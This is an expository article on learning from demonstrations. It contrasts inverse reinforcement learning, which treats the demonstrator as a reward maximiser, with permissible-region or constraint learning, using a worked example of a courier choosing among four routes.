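# Inverse reinforcement learning and permissible regions: what each assumes about the demonstrator

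## Two ways to read a demonstration

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by observing someone who already does it. Engineers use it when the behaviour they want is easier to show than to write down. A reinforcement learning system, which improves by trial and error, needs a numerical score for the steps it takes, and *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025) calls writing that score manual and laborious. Listing every rule the system must follow is no easier. For example, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the right gap between two cars merging on a motorway depends on speed, traffic and weather. Good drivers keep the right gap anyway, so it makes sense to learn from them.

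In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the designer assumes that the demonstrator was trying to maximise something, and has the machine infer what that was. The designer can instead make the much weaker assumption that the demonstrator's behaviour was acceptable, and have the machine find the limits of acceptable behaviour and choose freely within them.

Suppose a courier carries a parcel from a depot to a door. The four possible routes have lengths 4, 6, 7 and 9, and the shortest crosses a lawn. The courier takes the route of length 6 on three mornings.

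Someone who reads those mornings as a record of preferences will conclude that the courier likes short walks but dislikes treading on grass enough to walk 2 units further to avoid it. If they read them as a record of limits instead, they will conclude that the lawn is out of bounds, and may have no view on whether 7 is worse than 6. Gaurav concedes that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a person is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward, or doing some of each.

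### The courier's problem in formal terms

Researchers on both sides usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which one decision follows another. Its states are the places where the courier can stand, and its actions are the streets leading out of each place. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state after each action. For the courier they are all 0 or 1, since a street always leads to its far end. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the courier got there.

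The model also needs a starting state (the depot) and a reward function, which scores each state and action. Suppose for now that the reward is −1 for every unit of distance, so the four routes have total rewards of −4, −6, −7 and −9. Many MDPs also include a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. The courier's walk is short enough to leave it at 1.

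A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. "Always take the route of length 6" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at the depot between the lawn and the route of length 6". A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher expected total reward. If only distance mattered, the optimal policy would cross the lawn. The courier's choices on the three mornings therefore mean that either something besides distance matters to the courier or the courier is making a mistake.

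A demonstration is one recorded sequence of states and actions, which many papers call a trajectory. If a courier's walk is recorded each morning, each walk is one demonstration. Three walks along the same route don't determine the courier's policy, because they fit both a courier who always goes that way and one who usually does. Most papers call the demonstrator "the expert", which assumes a good deal about the demonstrator before any inference is made.

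Real tasks have too many states to score one at a time, so researchers often describe behaviour by its features and assume the reward is a weighted sum of them. Features are measured quantities such as distance covered or lawns crossed. A policy's feature expectations are its average totals of these quantities. Written as (distance, lawn crossings), they are (6, 0) for the route of length 6, (4, 1) for the lawn route, and (5, 0.5) for the coin-tossing courier.

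If the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same total reward, whatever the weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, as measured by the demonstrator's own reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. A machine can match the courier's 6 and 0 without learning how much the courier minds the grass.

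So far, a single reward has covered everything that matters to the courier. A constrained Markov decision process keeps limits separate from the reward by adding one or more costs to the MDP, each with a budget. The agent seeks the highest expected total reward among the policies that stay within the budgets. If each lawn crossing has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0, the lawn route is ruled out and the route of length 6 is the best one left. The reward still depends only on distance.

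A budget of 0 makes the constraint hard here, so the courier may never break it. Liu and colleagues call a constraint hard when its budget equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have. A larger budget makes it soft, which means some trajectories may exceed the budget as long as the average does not. With a budget of 0.1, the courier may cross the lawn one morning in ten. A courier who cares only about distance will use the whole allowance, which reduces the average walk from 6 to 5.8. That courier would still stay off the lawn three mornings in a row about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 cubed), so three mornings without a crossing are only weak evidence that the constraint is hard.

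Gaurav also considers probabilistic constraints, which set a minimum share of trajectories that must stay within the budget. For a courier who either crosses or does not, an average of 0.1 crossings is the same as a one-in-ten chance of crossing. When costs vary more, the average can meet the budget even if most trajectories exceed it. In one of Gaurav's illustrations, three trajectories average exactly the budget of 3, but only one stays within it.

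Gaurav explains both kinds of decision process with an example similar to the courier. A delivery truck can serve Company A, B or C for a reward of 5, 3 or 1, and then loses 1 for driving to a second warehouse. Serving A is best, for a total of 4. Now add a rule that the truck may never weigh more than 200 kilograms, and suppose it weighs 300, 200 and 100 kilograms on the trips to A, B and C. The best permitted trip is then to B, for a total of 2. An observer who sees only the truck pulling up at Company B, and doesn't know the rewards or the weight rule, could just as well conclude that B gives the highest reward.

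### What each reading takes a demonstration to show

If the courier was maximising a reward, a single walk gives three inequalities, because the chosen route of length 6 must score at least as high as each of the routes of length 4, 7 and 9. A reward that penalises only distance satisfies the inequalities for 7 and 9 but not the one for 4, the route across the lawn. Adding a penalty of more than 2 for each lawn crossing fixes this.

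In Gaurav's definition of IRL, a learned reward explains the demonstrations well if a policy trained to maximise it has a high probability of generating them. Distance with a lawn penalty of 3 meets this condition, but a penalty of 1 is too small, because a policy trained with it would walk across the grass.

This test is stricter than asking whether the courier's behaviour was optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes all four routes optimal, including the demonstrated one. But a machine can maximise that reward by taking any route, and if it picks at random it will reproduce the three mornings once in 64 attempts. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) call the large set of rewards that fit the behaviour a key issue. They propose picking a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the others.

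On the other reading, a permissible region is a set of acceptable behaviours with no ranking among them, and a demonstration shows that one behaviour belongs to the set. The courier's walk shows that the route taken is acceptable, whereas under IRL it gave three comparisons. It doesn't show whether the route of length 7 is worse than the route of length 6, because a courier allowed to use both might take the shorter one out of habit. The learner may take any route it has grounds to think acceptable, and it may choose for reasons that didn't matter to the courier. For example, a delivery robot might take the route of length 9 because there is a charging point on the way.

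Let Π be the set of policies available to the courier and π the policy that produced the demonstrations. In IRL, we look for a reward *R* such that π has the highest expected total of *R* in Π, preferably with no ties. On the permissible-region reading, we look for a subset *A* of Π and require only that π belong to it.

Suppose that on a fourth morning the courier takes the route of length 7. An observer who has settled on distance plus a lawn penalty now has to explain this choice. Perhaps it was a slip, or perhaps the courier cares about something that the features leave out. An observer who is only mapping which routes are acceptable can just add this one as the second known member of the region. For that observer, the second and third mornings added nothing, because the first had already shown that the route was acceptable. But if the observer assumes that the courier is a maximiser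 who sometimes slips, each repetition gives more reason for confidence.

However, if a demonstration shows only that one route is acceptable, the recordings from the three mornings don't establish whether the lawn is forbidden. They fit all eight sets of routes that contain the route of length 6, from that route alone up to all four. To conclude that the lawn is forbidden, an observer has to add a premise about what the courier wanted, roughly that anyone in a hurry would have taken the short cut if it had been allowed.

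Constraint inference, which learns constraints from demonstrations that respect them, does add such a premise, usually a known task reward such as reaching the goal quickly. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and fixing the reward narrows the search. They also describe the usual algorithm as adjusting the constraint until the resulting policy reproduces the demonstrations, which is the same test IRL uses. The methods that learn constraints are therefore not the same thing as the permissible-region reading.

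### Copying the actions and inferring nothing

Behavioural cloning learns a mapping from recorded states to recorded actions by ordinary supervised learning, much as an image classifier learns to label pictures. From the three mornings, it would learn to turn left at one corner and right at the next. It uses neither reading of the demonstration, so it infers no reward and no limits.

Behavioural cloning and IRL both aim to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour, so they are easy to confuse. Cloning learns only a policy that imitates the behaviour, whereas IRL learns a hypothesis about what the courier wanted and tests it by checking whether it reproduces the behaviour.

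Liu and colleagues point to two weaknesses of cloned policies. Small prediction errors can compound. One wrong turn puts the machine on a street where the courier never went, so it has no recordings to copy there and its next guess is likely to be worse. Cloned policies also transfer badly to an environment where the same actions have different effects. If the council closes a street halfway along the usual route, the cloned policy still turns towards it, whereas a machine with a learned reward can compare the remaining routes and a machine with learned limits can look for a route that stays within them. Ng and Russell had transfer in mind when they argued for learning a reward. In a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they hold that the reward, rather than the policy, is the transferable definition of a task.

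### Where the two readings came from

The maximising reading began in control engineering. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked how to find every performance index (the quantity a controller is built to optimise) for which a given rule for steering a system is optimal. Control theorists call this problem inverse optimal control. Kalman restricted himself to linear systems with quadratic losses, where he could give a complete answer, and *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) credits him with the first detailed analysis of that case.

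In RAND's *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, the analyst similarly starts from an optimal policy and the constraints, and solves for the criterion. In later work on constraint inference, the analyst instead solves for the constraints, given the behaviour and the criterion.

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) brought the inverse question to machine learning. Two years later, Ng and Russell derived three algorithms, two for an observer who knows the demonstrator's entire policy and one for the more realistic observer who has only a finite set of trajectories. They intended the method to be used for acquiring skilled behaviour from someone who has it and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

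By 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defined the field as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour. That is a larger claim than Kalman's. An engineer can reasonably ask what a controller optimises, because somebody may well have designed it to optimise something. A courier has preferences too, but saying that the courier's morning walk maximises them is a further assumption.

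Interest in learning limits came later, much of it from robotics. Liu and colleagues list 2016 and 2017 papers that recover particular kinds of constraint, such as geometric ones. In their account, the more general work starts with Chou and colleagues in 2018, who generated trajectories that scored better on the task objective than the demonstrated ones and used them to work out which regions must be off limits. For the courier, the better-scoring trajectory is the walk across the lawn. Scobee and Sastry followed in 2020 with a method for MDPs that looks for the set of constraints under which the demonstrations are most likely.

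These early methods mostly learned hard constraints; Gaurav and co-authors published a method for soft ones in 2023. Terminology still varies. Liu and colleagues use "inverse constrained reinforcement learning" for the whole field, including the common case where the reward is known. Gaurav uses that name only for learning the reward and the constraints together, and calls the case with a known reward and a single unknown constraint "inverse constraint learning".

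## Inverse reinforcement learning: the demonstrator as someone maximising a reward

Four papers published between 2000 and 2008 set out the main ways to model a reward-maximising demonstrator mathematically, each with slightly different assumptions about the demonstrator. In all four, the observer knows the states, the actions and where each action leads, but not the reward.

Suppose the courier's reward for a route is the negative of its length, minus a penalty *w* if the route crosses the lawn. The observer wants to know *w*.

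### Optimal behaviour as a set of inequalities

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assume that the demonstrator is a perfect maximiser. Whatever the courier does is optimal for the courier's own reward, and the observer looks for every reward that would make that behaviour optimal.

Comparing the courier's policy with every other policy would be hopeless in a large task, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Fortunately it is enough to check single departures. A policy is optimal if there is no state in which taking some other action once, and then going back to the policy, would raise the expected total. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives Ng and Russell's condition from this fact. Let *R* be the list of rewards, one for each state, and γ the discount factor. Let P be the table of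 transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, and Pₐ the table for always taking action *a*. With I as the identity matrix, the expected total from each state onwards is (I − γP)⁻¹R, and the policy is optimal exactly when

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action *a*.

This is a list of linear inequalities in the rewards, one for each state and each alternative action. If the courier picks a route at the depot, the inequalities reduce to the three earlier comparisons, and the route of length 6 is optimal when *w* is at least 2, with a tie at exactly 2.

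So *w* could be 2.1 or 50. The calculation also assumes that each unit of distance carries a penalty of 1. If the observer doesn't know that penalty either and calls it *c*, the conditions become *c* ≥ 0 and *w* ≥ 2*c*. These conditions allow *c* = 0, which would describe a courier who hates treading on grass and doesn't mind how far they walk. Watching the courier take the same route for another 300 mornings would not change the conditions.

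Ng and Russell prefer rewards that sharply separate the demonstrated behaviour from the alternatives, which narrows the choice. With *c* back at 1, the route of length 6 beats the runner-up by *w* − 2 until *w* reaches 3. Beyond that, the runner-up is the route of length 7, and the gap stays at 1. An observer who wants the widest gap and then the smallest penalty will choose *w* = 3. This convention is reasonable, but the courier's behaviour fits *w* = 2.5 equally well.

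Assuming that the demonstrator maximises reward perfectly also makes the method brittle. If the courier takes the route of length 7 on the fourth morning, the observer needs a single reward that makes routes of length 6 and 7 both optimal. This is possible only if *c* = 0, so one odd walk forces the observer to conclude that the courier never cared about distance.

### Matching the demonstrator's totals

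Abbeel and Ng think of the demonstrator as trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features. Their guarantee rests on a weaker assumption, because it also holds for a demonstrator who tries to do this and does it badly.

Let θ be the demonstrator's weights and μ the feature expectations of a policy, so that the policy's expected total reward is θ·μ. For any weights of length at most 1,

|θ·μ(learner) − θ·μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator)‖.

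If the learner's average totals are within 0.01 of the demonstrator's, its reward is also within 0.01 of the demonstrator's for all such weights. The learner therefore doesn't need to know the real weights, but it does need the right list of features. If the courier also cares about noise and the list has only distance and lawn crossings, a machine could match the courier's distance of 6 and 0 lawn crossings by taking another street full of noisy roadworks.

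The algorithm alternates between two steps. It picks the weights under which the demonstrator outscores all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then finds the best policy for those weights. When the margin is close to zero, some mixture of the policies found matches the demonstrator.

On the courier's streets, the search takes three policies if the machine starts with the lawn route, whose feature expectations are (4, 1) against the courier's (6, 0). The weights that best separate the two are about +0.89 for distance and −0.45 for a lawn crossing. These weights reward walking further, so the best policy is the route of length 9, at (9, 0). The next weights must favour the courier over both (4, 1) and (9, 0), and the widest margin comes from penalising a lawn crossing 5 times as heavily as a unit of distance. Under that reward, the best policy is the route of length 6, which matches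 the courier's feature expectations, so the search ends.

The intermediate reward is a poor guess about the courier, who gives no sign of liking long walks. The final ratio of 5 is hardly better, since it depends on which routes the machine happened to try. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the procedure as a contest between a classifier and a learner. The classifier, which Abbeel and Ng call a reward function, is meant to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the machine's attempts, while the learner searches for behaviour that the classifier will label as the demonstrator's.

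### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the perfect maximiser with one who sometimes slips. In their model the probability that the demonstrator takes action *a* in state *s* is proportional to

exp(α Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking *a* and acting optimally afterwards. Such a demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, which means that better options are likelier but not certain. The number α measures the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows it approaches perfect maximising.

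With α = 1 and a single choice among four routes at the depot, the courier's probabilities are as follows.

| Route | *w* = 0 | *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length 4, across the lawn | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Length 6 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Length 7 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Length 9 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The 0.11 is exp(−6) divided by the sum of exp(−4), exp(−6), exp(−7) and exp(−9). Setting *w* = 2 changes exp(−4) to exp(−6), which raises the result to 0.41.

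The observer then applies Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior probability of each reward by the probability of the recorded choices under that reward. An observer who initially considers *w* = 0 and *w* = 2 equally likely will favour *w* = 2 by 3.6 to 1 after one morning and by about 48 to 1 after three. The fourth morning, when the courier took the route of length 7, no longer causes a problem. That choice has probability 0.15 under *w* = 2 and 0.04 under *w* = 0, so it is further evidence that the courier avoids the lawn.

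These odds depend heavily on α. If the observer sets it to 0.25, the odds in favour of *w* = 2 after the same three mornings are only 1.7 to 1. The observer can't infer both α and the scale of the reward from the courier's choices, because doubling every reward and halving α leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Scobee and Sastry (2019) therefore drop their version of α in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and fold it into the reward.

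The inferred reward also depends on the observer's prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer with no opinion about the reward, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior where most states probably have a reward near zero. Ng and Russell's way of breaking ties amounts to a belief about which rewards are common. Ramachandran and Amir prove that if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior.

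They also prove that when the reward is uncertain, following the optimal policy for the mean reward gives the smallest average loss. At odds of 48 to 1 between *w* = 2 and *w* = 0, the mean is 1.96, so a machine that follows this rule will cross the lawn, even though the courier never did. This is correct given the two hypotheses, since crossing is no worse than not crossing at *w* = 2 and better by 2 at *w* = 0. However, a sensible observer would have included some larger values of *w*.

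Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, using two flawed simulated demonstrators. One was a learner stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. Neither demonstrator's mistakes exactly fit the formula, yet the Bayesian method came closer than Ng and Russell's to both the true reward and the best policy. This suggests that the method can work when errors take a somewhat different form, but it isn't evidence that people have such rewards, because the experimenters gave every simulated demonstrator one.

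### Probabilities for whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the problem that many different mixtures of behaviour can have the same feature expectations, which Abbeel and Ng's method leaves unresolved. For example, the courier walked 6, 6, 6 and 7 on the four mornings, an average of 6.25. A machine can match that average by mixing the routes of length 6 and 7 in the ratio 3 to 1, or by mixing the routes of length 6 and 9 in the ratio 11 to 1, even though the courier never took the route of length 9.

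Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture with the greatest entropy, which is the most evenly spread one that still matches the totals. It has no preferences beyond those that the totals require. In a task without chance events, it gives each path ζ the probability

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z,

where f(ζ) is the path's feature totals and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Among the three routes that avoid the grass, matching an average of 6.25 gives probabilities of about 0.78, 0.21 and 0.01, with each unit of distance costing about 1.33.

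This demonstrator is also Boltzmann-rational, but chooses among whole paths instead of choosing again at every corner. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each path a probability of 1/3, while the corner-by-corner model gives 1/2 to the path with a separate first stretch and 1/4 to each of the others. In the courier example, if the routes of length 4 and 6 leave the depot by one street, and those of length 7 and 9 by another, then at *w* = 2 the corner-by-corner model gives the route of length 6 a probability of 0.37, down from 0.41.

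The algorithm fits the weights by adjusting them until the model's predicted totals match the demonstrated totals. At *w* = 2 the model predicts 0.41 lawn crossings a morning, but the courier made none, so *w* has to rise. Because there are no crossings on record, *w* rises without limit, and the probability of the route of length 6 rises towards 0.71. If the courier had crossed the lawn one morning in ten, *w* would have settled at about 3.85.

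To handle chance events, Ziebart and colleagues weight each path by the probability of its chance outcomes as well as by its reward, an approximation they justify by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Suppose a street is equally likely to turn out 4 or 8 units long. Its average length is 6, but the approximation makes the courier nearly four times as likely to choose it as a street that is always 6 units long, as though the courier could count on the shorter length. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain a later method, maximum causal entropy IRL, in which the demonstrator chooses without knowing how chance events will turn out.

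Ziebart and colleagues studied real demonstrators, 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network with over 300,000 states and fitted a single set of weights for all the drivers. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72 per cent for a model that predicts the fastest route. The overlap was at least 90 per cent on 53 per cent of trips, compared with 43 per cent of trips for the fastest-route model.

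That is a real gain in prediction, though most of the accuracy comes from assuming that drivers want to get there quickly. Before fitting any model, Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. Drivers presumably looked least like maximisers in the cyclic and noisy trips.

### The premises, tried on the courier

An observer needs several assumptions to treat a recovered reward as what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. These assumptions are easy to miss because they don't appear in the formulas.

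IRL assumes that a reward exists and that the observer can write it in the model's terms. Arora and Doshi's (2021) survey notes that most IRL methods ascribe an MDP to the observed agent, which commits the observer to a reward that depends on the present state and action. If the courier never takes the same route two mornings running, a reward on streets can't express that, because the streets are the same every day. Scobee and Sastry give another example of this problem, having to do one thing before another. The observer can often fix such cases by adding yesterday's route, or the errand already done, to the state, but has to guess what to add.

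The features can fail in the same way. Suppose the courier avoids the short cut because of a dog. If the observer records only distance and lawn crossings, the method will attribute the avoidance to a dislike of grass. Its predictions will be right on this street as long as the dog lives there, but may be wrong elsewhere or after the dog leaves.

The demonstrator must also maximise that reward, apart from errors of a kind the observer knows. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, makes the working assumption that the expert acts optimally or nearly so. Ramachandran and Amir more explicitly require a demonstrator who isn't exploring and whose policy doesn't change with time or with earlier events. These conditions let them multiply the probabilities of separate choices. Suppose a courier picked a route on the first morning and has followed it out of habit ever since. The record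 contains one decision, so the odds should be 3.6 to 1, but an observer who treats it as three separate choices will report 48 to 1. Other mismatches between the error model and the person can also mislead the observer.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds even if the demonstrator does not maximise the reward, but a machine that matches a poor demonstrator's feature totals will perform as poorly as the demonstrator.

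The formulas also assume that the demonstrator knows the true map and chooses from every route on it. If a hedge hides the way across the lawn from the courier, the real choice was among three routes. The route of length 6 then has probability 0.71 at every value of *w*, so the three mornings give no evidence about the courier's attitude to grass. An observer who doesn't know about the hedge will still report odds of 48 to 1. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues) notes that classical IRL also assumes the person acts optimally in isolation, which leaves out choices made for the benefit of whoever is watching.

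Together, these premises mean that the demonstrator's choice is evidence that every other option was worse. If a courier could take a thousand routes from the depot to a customer's door, a single walk would count as evidence that the other 999 were worse, even though the courier never considered most of them.

IRL gets its power from assuming that the demonstrator is maximising a reward. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of feedback in a small grid world, with five items of each. Demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, because each one implies many inequalities, whereas a direct comparison between two trajectories gives only one. But the extra inequalities depend on that assumption, and most of them are unfounded if the courier was merely using a route that was good enough.

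### What the behaviour leaves undetermined

Even if every premise holds, the reward may not be identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't single it out. The zero reward satisfies all of Ng and Russell's inequalities, and so does any positive multiple of a reward that satisfies them.

Another family of equivalent rewards is less obvious. Suppose a church stands on the route of length 6, and we add 5 to the courier's reward for arriving at the church and subtract 5 for leaving it. Every route's total is unchanged, so the courier behaves the same, but an observer who saw this reward might conclude that the courier wants to visit the church.

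More generally, we can pick any number Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from *s* to *s′*. With γ = 1, the additions along a route cancel except at its ends, leaving Φ(door) − Φ(depot), which is the same for all four routes. This is potential shaping, which the course notes *Inverse RL* trace to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Allowing for mistakes doesn't help tell the rewards apart, because adding the same constant to every route's total leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged. The difference shows only if the task changes, for example if a machine is free to end its walk at the church, where it can collect the 5 and stay.

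Demonstrations also don't show how the courier ranks the routes not chosen. At *w* = 2.5 the lawn route scores −6.5 and beats the route of length 7, but at *w* = 4 it scores −8 and ranks below that route. The courier who always takes the best route behaves the same way in both cases. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward.

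Given enough mornings, a courier who makes Boltzmann mistakes is more informative than one who makes none. At *w* = 2 the routes of length 6 and 7 have probabilities 0.41 and 0.15, and the logarithm of their ratio is 1, which equals the difference in reward. This extra information comes entirely from the courier's mistakes, so it is only as reliable as the assumption about their form. It also accumulates slowly, since this courier takes the route of length 9 about one morning in fifty.

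Asking the courier to compare routes narrows *w* more quickly than watching them walk. If they would rather walk 7 than cross the lawn, *w* is above 3. If they would rather cross the lawn than walk 9, it is below 5. Larian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from a demonstrator who never errs, comparisons between any two trajectories leave a smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations do. Comparisons have this advantage only when there are unchosen options left to rank. With only two routes, watching one walk would give the same inequality as asking for one comparison.

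Comparisons also have limits. No question about these four routes can distinguish *w* = 3.5 from *w* = 4.5, because both rank the routes in the same order. And if none of the routes passes a school, nothing the courier does or says about them will reveal how much the courier minds walking past one. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if the trajectories available in one environment don't differ in some respect that matters to the reward, even unlimited feedback from that environment leaves the reward ambiguous.

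For Abbeel and Ng's purpose, none of this ambiguity matters as long as the machine works on the streets where the courier walked, because totals of 6 and 0 are as good as the courier's own under every reward that remains possible. The ambiguity matters when the machine uses its learned reward somewhere else. The algorithm finished with a penalty of 5 for crossing the lawn. If the courier's real penalty is 2.5, and going round a lawn in the next neighbourhood adds 4 to the walk, the courier would cut across but the machine will go round. If the real penalty is 10 and going round adds 8, the machine will walk across grass that the courier would have avoided.

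## Permissible regions: the demonstrator as someone staying within limits

Let *x* be a situation, such as a particular depot and door, and *y* an act, here a whole walk from the depot to the door. A permissible region gives each situation *x* a set *A*(*x*) of acceptable acts, and the demonstrator always chooses from that set. For the courier's usual job, *A*(*x*) is some subset of the four routes that includes the route of length 6. Because the whole walk counts as one act, several good streets can't make up for a bad one.

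### A region is a reward with ties

We can turn any region into a reward function by setting

r(x, y) = 1 if y is in A(x), and 0 otherwise.

Someone who maximises this reward always does something acceptable and doesn't care which acceptable thing it is. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, use this translation for questions with several correct answers. They also reverse it, starting from a reward and treating the top-scoring answers to each question as the correct ones.

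A courier who merely stays within limits is formally also maximising a reward, so IRL can represent them. The two readings differ in what the observer assumes about how the courier chooses among routes with equal reward.

IRL methods differ on how the demonstrator chooses among equally good options. Ng and Russell's inequalities allow ties and don't restrict how the demonstrator breaks them, although their preference for a wide margin favours rewards without ties. Boltzmann models give equal probabilities to options with equal rewards. If the reward is 1 inside the permissible region and 0 outside it, a Boltzmann-rational courier is equally likely to take any route in the region and occasionally takes one outside it. With three acceptable routes, one route across the lawn and an α of 3, the courier takes each acceptable route with probability 0.33 and crosses the lawn with probability 0.016.

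### How the courier picks an acceptable route

An observer can assume that the courier picks arbitrarily from the permissible region, picks uniformly at random from it, or follows their own interest within it. Constraint inference usually makes the third assumption.

If the pick is arbitrary, the courier may alternate between acceptable routes, stick to one for years, or never use some of them. The observer can't calculate the probability of what they saw on the three mornings, because the assumption doesn't specify how often a courier with four acceptable routes would take the route of length 6. So all eight regions that contain that route still fit equally well, and four of them also contain the lawn route. An observer who considers the eight equally likely will give the lawn route a 50 per cent chance of being acceptable, even after 300 mornings on the route of length 6.

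If the courier picks uniformly at random among the acceptable routes, the same mornings are informative. A courier with four acceptable routes takes each with probability 1/4, so the probability of taking the route of length 6 three times in a row is 1/64. With three acceptable routes it is 1/27, and with only one it is 1. The last column below gives the probability of each region for an observer who initially considered all eight equally likely.

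| Acceptable routes | Number of such regions | Probability of the three mornings | Probability of each region afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 1/27 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 1/64 | 1.0% |

Adding up the probabilities of the regions that contain the lawn route gives a 14 per cent chance that crossing is acceptable, but the chance is the same for the routes of length 7 and length 9. Assuming a uniform pick gives the observer reason to think that the region is small, but not to suspect that the lawn in particular is off limits, because the calculation doesn't use the lengths of the routes. The observer has reason to single out the lawn only if they assume that the courier would have liked to take the short cut.

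Like the Boltzmann odds, these numbers hold only if the courier makes a separate choice each morning. If the courier chose a route on the first morning and then repeated it out of habit, the odds in favour of a region with one route over a region with all four are 4 to 1 instead of 64 to 1.

Deciding what counts as one act is a less obvious difficulty. Suppose the observer starts recording which pavement the courier uses, and this splits the route of length 9 into two. The widest region now has five members, and the probability of the three mornings under it falls from 1/64 to 1/125, although neither the courier nor the rules have changed. The problem is much worse for written answers, since changing a comma produces a different text.

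### Why acceptable examples never refute a region that is too wide

Suppose that only the routes of length 6 and 7 are acceptable. If a machine guesses that only the route of length 6 is acceptable, the courier will refute that guess the first time he or she takes the route of length 7. But watching the courier can never refute the guess that all four routes are acceptable, because that guess allows every route the courier takes. To refute it, someone would have to show the machine an unacceptable route and label it as such.

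E. Mark Gold studied the same problem for languages in 1967. A learner receives sentences one at a time and guesses the language after each. He called a class of languages learnable if some algorithm eventually settles on the right guess for every language in the class, according to his abstract as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography. One way to present a language is as a "text", a sequence that contains every sentence of the language at least once and nothing else.

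To produce a text, the demonstrator must eventually use every acceptable route, which an arbitrary pick doesn't require. A courier who never uses one of the acceptable routes is staying within limits but isn't producing a text. If the courier eventually uses them all, the four-route problem becomes easy. The machine guesses exactly the set of routes it has seen, and that guess is correct from the morning the last of them appears, though the machine cannot determine when that has happened.

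This strategy can fail when the number of acts is unlimited. Suppose the routes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever, and the acceptable region may be any finite set of routes or all of them. A courier takes route 1 every day until the machine guesses "only route 1", then adds route 2 until it guesses "only 1 and 2", then adds route 3, and so on. Any algorithm then fails in one of two ways. If at some stage the machine never makes the expected guess, the courier keeps to the same routes and the machine fails to learn that finite region. If it always makes the expected guess, the courier eventually uses every route, which is a valid demonstration of the unlimited region, but the machine keeps changing its guess and never settles on that region.

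Removing the unlimited region from the list would solve the problem, because a machine can learn any finite region by guessing that it contains only the examples seen so far. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge accordingly define learnability as a property of a class of languages. Whether a machine can learn a region from acceptable examples likewise depends on which other regions it has to consider.

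Gold's result interested cognitive scientists because children seem to learn grammar with little information about which sentences are wrong. As Johnson (2004) describes the argument, something must then stop a child from settling on a language that is too permissive, and it is most plausibly innate. Johnson adds that views differ about exactly what the theorem shows. One reason for caution is that the proof needs a demonstrator who, like the awkward courier, times each new example to disrupt the learner, and parents presumably don't do this.

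If the demonstrator picks uniformly from the permissible region, this makes up for some of the missing negative examples. Each morning the courier takes the route of length 6, the odds favouring a region with only that route over a region with four routes grow by a factor of 4, so the wider region becomes less likely even though no example rules it out. More generally, if one region has *n* members and another has *N*, each example that belongs to both multiplies the odds in favour of the first by *N*/*n*. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, who used this effect in 2001 to explain how people generalise from a handful of examples, call it the size principle. It assumes that the examples are random draws from the region, but a courier who prefers one route will produce the same repetitions from a region of any size.

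### Assumptions about the rules or about the demonstrator

Joshi and colleagues ask what a machine can learn without assuming anything about how the demonstrator chooses among acceptable answers. The machine receives *m* questions, each with one answer from the demonstrator, but no scores. It must then answer new questions from the same source nearly as well as the demonstrator would. A maths question may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, and the machine needs to produce only one of them.

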